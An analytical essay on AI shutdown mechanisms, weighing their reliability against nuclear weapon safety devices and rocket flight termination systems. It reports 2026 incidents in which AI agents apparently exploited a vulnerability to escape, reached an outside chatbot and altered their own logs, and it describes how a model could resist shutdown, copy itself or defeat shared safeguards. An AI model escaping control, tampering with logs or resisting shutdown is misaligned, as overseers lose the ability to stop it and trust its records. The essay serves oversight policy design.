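Grid disconnection shows that independence isn't worth much by itself. A utility's equipment is about as separate from an AI model as any switch could be, but backup generators would keep the servers running until the diesel ran out. Software can stop a model quickly, but it isn't independent because it shares machines, networks and administrators with the model. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says that much safety work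 is in the software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware".

Unlike the other four mechanisms, a statutory duty can't itself stop a server. It requires someone to maintain a switch, so its results in the first three columns depend on the switch. Congress could require one that fails closed, but neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act does, so a developer could satisfy either with a command that an engineer types.

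All five mechanisms fail the fourth test. A warhead is a single object with a closed surface, so its designers can list every cable that passes through it. A model has no such surface, since anyone who copies the file creates a path that the switch's designers didn't know about. Even all five mechanisms combined would not stop a copy running on old chips in an ordinary office.

### Five steps at 95 percent

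A stop succeeds only if people or software detect the problem, decide to act, find every copy, transmit the order and execute it. Suppose that each step works 95 percent of the time and that the steps are independent. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements for any of them. The chance that all five succeed is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The stop therefore fails nearly one time in four, even though each step looks dependable. This estimate assumes that the steps fail independently. If failures never occurred together, the stop would work 75 percent of the time, and if they always occurred together, it would work 95 percent of the time.

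Changing the inputs shows where improvement would help.

| Assumption | Chance that the stop succeeds |
|---|---|
| All five steps work 95% of the time | 77% |
| Execution is perfect; the other steps stay at 95% | 81% |
| Detection and decision rise to 99%; the other steps stay at 95% | 84% |
| Detection falls to 50%; the other steps stay at 95% | 41% |
| All five steps work 99.9% of the time | 99.5% |

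A flawless switch would add only four percentage points if nothing else improved. Most of the proposed laws focus on the switch, while OpenAI's worst failures in June and July were in detection and decision.

Finding every copy also gets harder as copies multiply. If a developer could stop any given copy 99.9 percent of the time, and failures were independent, it would stop all copies about 90 percent of the time if there were 100, but only 37 percent of the time if there were 1,000.

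A developer can try again if the first attempt fails. If a second attempt had the same 77 percent chance of success and failed independently of the first, the chance of eventual success would rise to 95 percent. But the second attempt would come later and might fail for the same reason as the first. In July, OpenAI needed six more days to find the last version of a model it thought it had stopped.

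### Three million trials

Testing could replace these invented figures with real ones, but it takes a surprising number of tests to support a strong claim. If a switch fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

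(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly n = 3 ÷ p

Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 8,200 years of daily drills. A rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, and the 95 percent success rate assumed for each step takes 59. A company that ran a full drill every week could therefore support the 95 percent figure in a little over a year if every drill succeeded.

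Software is easier to test repeatedly than weapon parts because stopping a test job doesn't use up the switch, and a company could run the tests on many jobs at once. With 1,000 jobs at a time and a minute for each test, three million stops would take about two days. OpenAI could in principle collect more direct evidence about Control Room's last step than Sandia ever could about a strong link.

Three million test stops on a healthy network would still only be evidence about healthy networks, and a serious incident would probably involve overloaded servers, missing staff or stolen credentials. The tests would also leave out the human steps, because an on-call engineer can't judge three million ambiguous alerts and would behave differently after the first few.

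### Two channels with one cause

Nobody could test a weapon three million times, so its designers multiplied the failure probabilities of separate devices. This is valid only if the devices fail independently, and Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

The same reasoning suggests giving an AI developer two ways to stop a model, such as a software permission and a breaker. Suppose, again for illustration, that each channel fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 attempts:

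0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause alone occurs 0.1 percent of the time. The remaining failures, at 0.9 percent for each channel, still coincide occasionally:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

The pair now fails about once in 1,000 attempts, ten times the rate in the first calculation. If the same cause could also disable a third channel, adding that channel would leave the failure rate at about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million for three independent channels.

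An AI company's shutdown channels could fail together for many reasons. Two channels might accept the same administrator's password, run over the same network, or wait for an order from the same person. According to The Insider, OpenAI has a second model watch each frontier model during training, and this monitor can have Control Room stop the job. A monitor built much like the model it watches could share its blind spots, though evidently not all of them, since OpenAI credits the monitor with catching the September agent that reached an outside chatbot.

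Sandia National Laboratories guards against shared causes of failure through its organization as well as its engineering. Its design process requires the layers of protection to have independent causes of failure. The people who assess the design have separate funding and a separate chain of management from those who build it, and they assess it repeatedly, from the first design to dismantlement. An AI developer that designs, tests and reports on its own switch has none of that separation.

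### A fire does not choose its path

All of these calculations assume that failures happen by chance. That assumption suits a fire, which spreads according to heat, fuel and air, but a capable agent that failed to defeat a strong link through one cable might look for another.

The odds of an accidental failure are little help in estimating the risk from such an opponent. An accident is very unlikely to produce a strong link's signal, but someone who knows the pattern and has the equipment to send it can do so in one attempt. Similarly, an agent can get through a software flaw as soon as it finds it, even if no ordinary fault would trigger that flaw in a century.

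The 2026 incidents include both a failure that resembles an accident and one in which agents searched for a way out. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* contrasts Anthropic's models, which had internet access by mistake, with OpenAI's, which exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out.

Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent that wanted to keep running could also make several safeguards fail together. In the earlier example, the shared cause accounted for a tenth of failures, but such an agent could raise that share to nearly all of them. A second channel would then add little unless the agent could not interfere with it.

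It is uncertain how likely this is. Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that experiments on deception and resistance to shutdown are reason enough to prepare. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A kill switch could help only while regaining control was still possible. For incidents in which it is impossible, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

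### Locks against people

Nuclear designers also had to plan for thieves, rogue officers and allies who might seize a weapon. They built separate devices for this, which are in some ways a fairer comparison for AI than the strong link.

*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Defense Department manual, describes three of the mechanisms. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps the arming circuits from working until someone enters the right code. Command disablement lets someone with authority disable critical parts of the warhead. Active protection can detect tampering and disable the warhead without waiting for a person.

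A PAL and a strong link both require a signal, but a PAL's code must be secret, while a strong link's pattern usually isn't secret and must instead be unlike anything an accident produces. The first PALs were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later electronic versions used six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. From 1961, engineers at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, worked on making the weapon unusable if somebody tried to bypass the lock, because they thought an unbreakable lock was the wrong goal.

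The Defense Department claims much less for these devices than for strong links. Its manual says that use control measures "prevent or delay" unauthorized use and that PALs delay deliberate acts, but it gives no one-in-a-million figure. It also lists procedures and physical security as parts of the same system, so the department does not expect the lock to hold indefinitely on its own.

Delay is valuable when a weapon is stolen because the weapon is in one place and armed people are looking for it. If they recover it before the thief gets past the lock, the danger is over. Encryption can likewise delay the use of stolen model weights, but recovering them achieves much less because the thief may have copied them, and the defenders can never be sure they have found every copy.

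Command disablement is the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI kill switch, since a person has to decide to use it. A guard force about to lose a storage site could disable the warheads inside, and whoever captured them would have to replace the damaged parts. A developer could destroy its model's weights, or the key that decrypts them, before an intruder reached them. Both actions work only on what the defenders still hold, and a model, unlike a warhead, could already have copied itself to another site.

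PALs also depended on the people who ran them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the unlock codes for American Minuteman missiles had for years been eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied it. Navy weapons at sea relied on procedures involving much of the crew instead of PALs, partly because it was hard to communicate reliably with submarines. An AI customer on an isolated network would object to remote permission for the same reason, and a developer under commercial pressure might be just as tempted to set an easy code.

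Even a PAL is designed to stop opponents outside the weapon, because a warhead can't try to defeat its own lock. A sufficiently capable model could attempt the equivalent of guessing the code, persuading an officer to reveal it, and rewriting the lock.

### The kill switch on a rocket

Rockets are a better precedent for stopping something already in motion. A large rocket could veer off course and hit a town, so it carries a flight termination system, usually explosive charges that tear open the propellant tanks. An operator on the ground can trigger the system, and in newer versions an onboard computer can do so on its own.

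The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required this kill switch to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, which allows one failure in 1,000. The supporting analysis had to account for storage, transport and maintenance, and launch operators had to look for any single fault that could defeat the system. US military test ranges still used the same reliability figure in 2025.

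One failure in 1,000 is a thousand times more than the accident standard for a nuclear weapon allows. The figure is "predicted" because launch operators derive it from tests and analysis of the parts, much as Sandia does, instead of destroying 3,000 rockets to demonstrate it.

Current rules are also stricter when the danger is greater. According to the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on aborting the flight needs a "highly reliable" system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas outside its control. That equals a one-in-100 chance of a single casualty if the failure happens. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is acceptable. A law on AI could use similar tiers and require a more reliable switch for a model with dangerous hacking skills than for a translation service.

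On April 20, 2023, the destruct system on SpaceX's first full Starship rocket failed at the last step during a test flight from Texas. When the rocket began to tumble, its onboard computer automatically issued the destruct command. SpaceX said all the detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for another 40 seconds, O'Callaghan writes in *Aerospace America*, until the atmosphere tore it apart over the Gulf of Mexico. Elon Musk said the system needed a much longer explosive cord. Detection, decision and transmission had all worked, but the charges were too weak for the largest rocket ever flown. A developer could make the same mistake by relying on a shutdown switch designed for last year's model.

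The FAA (2023), the American aviation regulator, closed the investigation that September and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the automatic safety system. SpaceX's license had covered a single launch. To fly again, the company had to show the FAA that it had made the corrections.

On other flights, people made the wrong decision about whether to terminate. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course just after liftoff and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest there were hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer quoted by O'Callaghan, officials chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand made the opposite error by ending the first flight of Rocket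 Lab's Electron after losing contact with it. A programming error in ground equipment had cut the signal.

### What rockets have and AI lacks

A safety officer watches one vehicle, which can't copy itself, on a flight that lasts minutes, and everyone involved is awake and expecting trouble. By contrast, AI agents run around the clock by the thousands, and OpenAI's alarms came on weekends. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an automatic system takes milliseconds.

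The officer also has a clear line to enforce. Engineers work out before launch where the rocket may safely fly, so any departure from that corridor can be measured. "Loss of control" has no comparable boundary. Thresholds such as gaining administrator access are only a partial substitute, because an agent can do serious harm without crossing them.

If a launch operator tracks a rocket using the rocket's own guidance data, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an independent source to validate the data before anyone bases a decision to terminate the flight on it. AI developers rely heavily on logs and transcripts produced on the same systems that the agents use, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered theirs. Network records from equipment that no agent can reach would be the nearest equivalent to independent radar tracking of a rocket.

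Launch sites are next to oceans and deserts so that debris can fall away from people, but shutting down a widely used AI model disrupts the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The rocket regulator can also refuse the next launch until the company has fixed the problem, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act sets no conditions for restarting a model.

Law and engineering could supply several of these conditions. Regulators could require independent records, a list of triggers, substitute services for essential customers, and approval before a restart. But they couldn't make a model impossible to copy, or guarantee that it, like a rocket, wouldn't resist being shut down.

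Lawmakers could still set a numerical standard for part of the task. In the 1950s, according to Weaver, one Defense Department study chose acceptable odds for an accidental nuclear explosion by assuming the public would tolerate one about as often as a major natural disaster. Nobody has made even that rough a choice for AI. Lawmakers could start by borrowing the 0.999 figure for the copies a developer runs itself, with a time limit for each stop. An inspector who ordered ten stops an hour at random could collect the necessary 3,000 trials in under two weeks. Attempts to evade the switch would need a separate test, in which skilled people and capable models tried to keep a job running after the order to stop.
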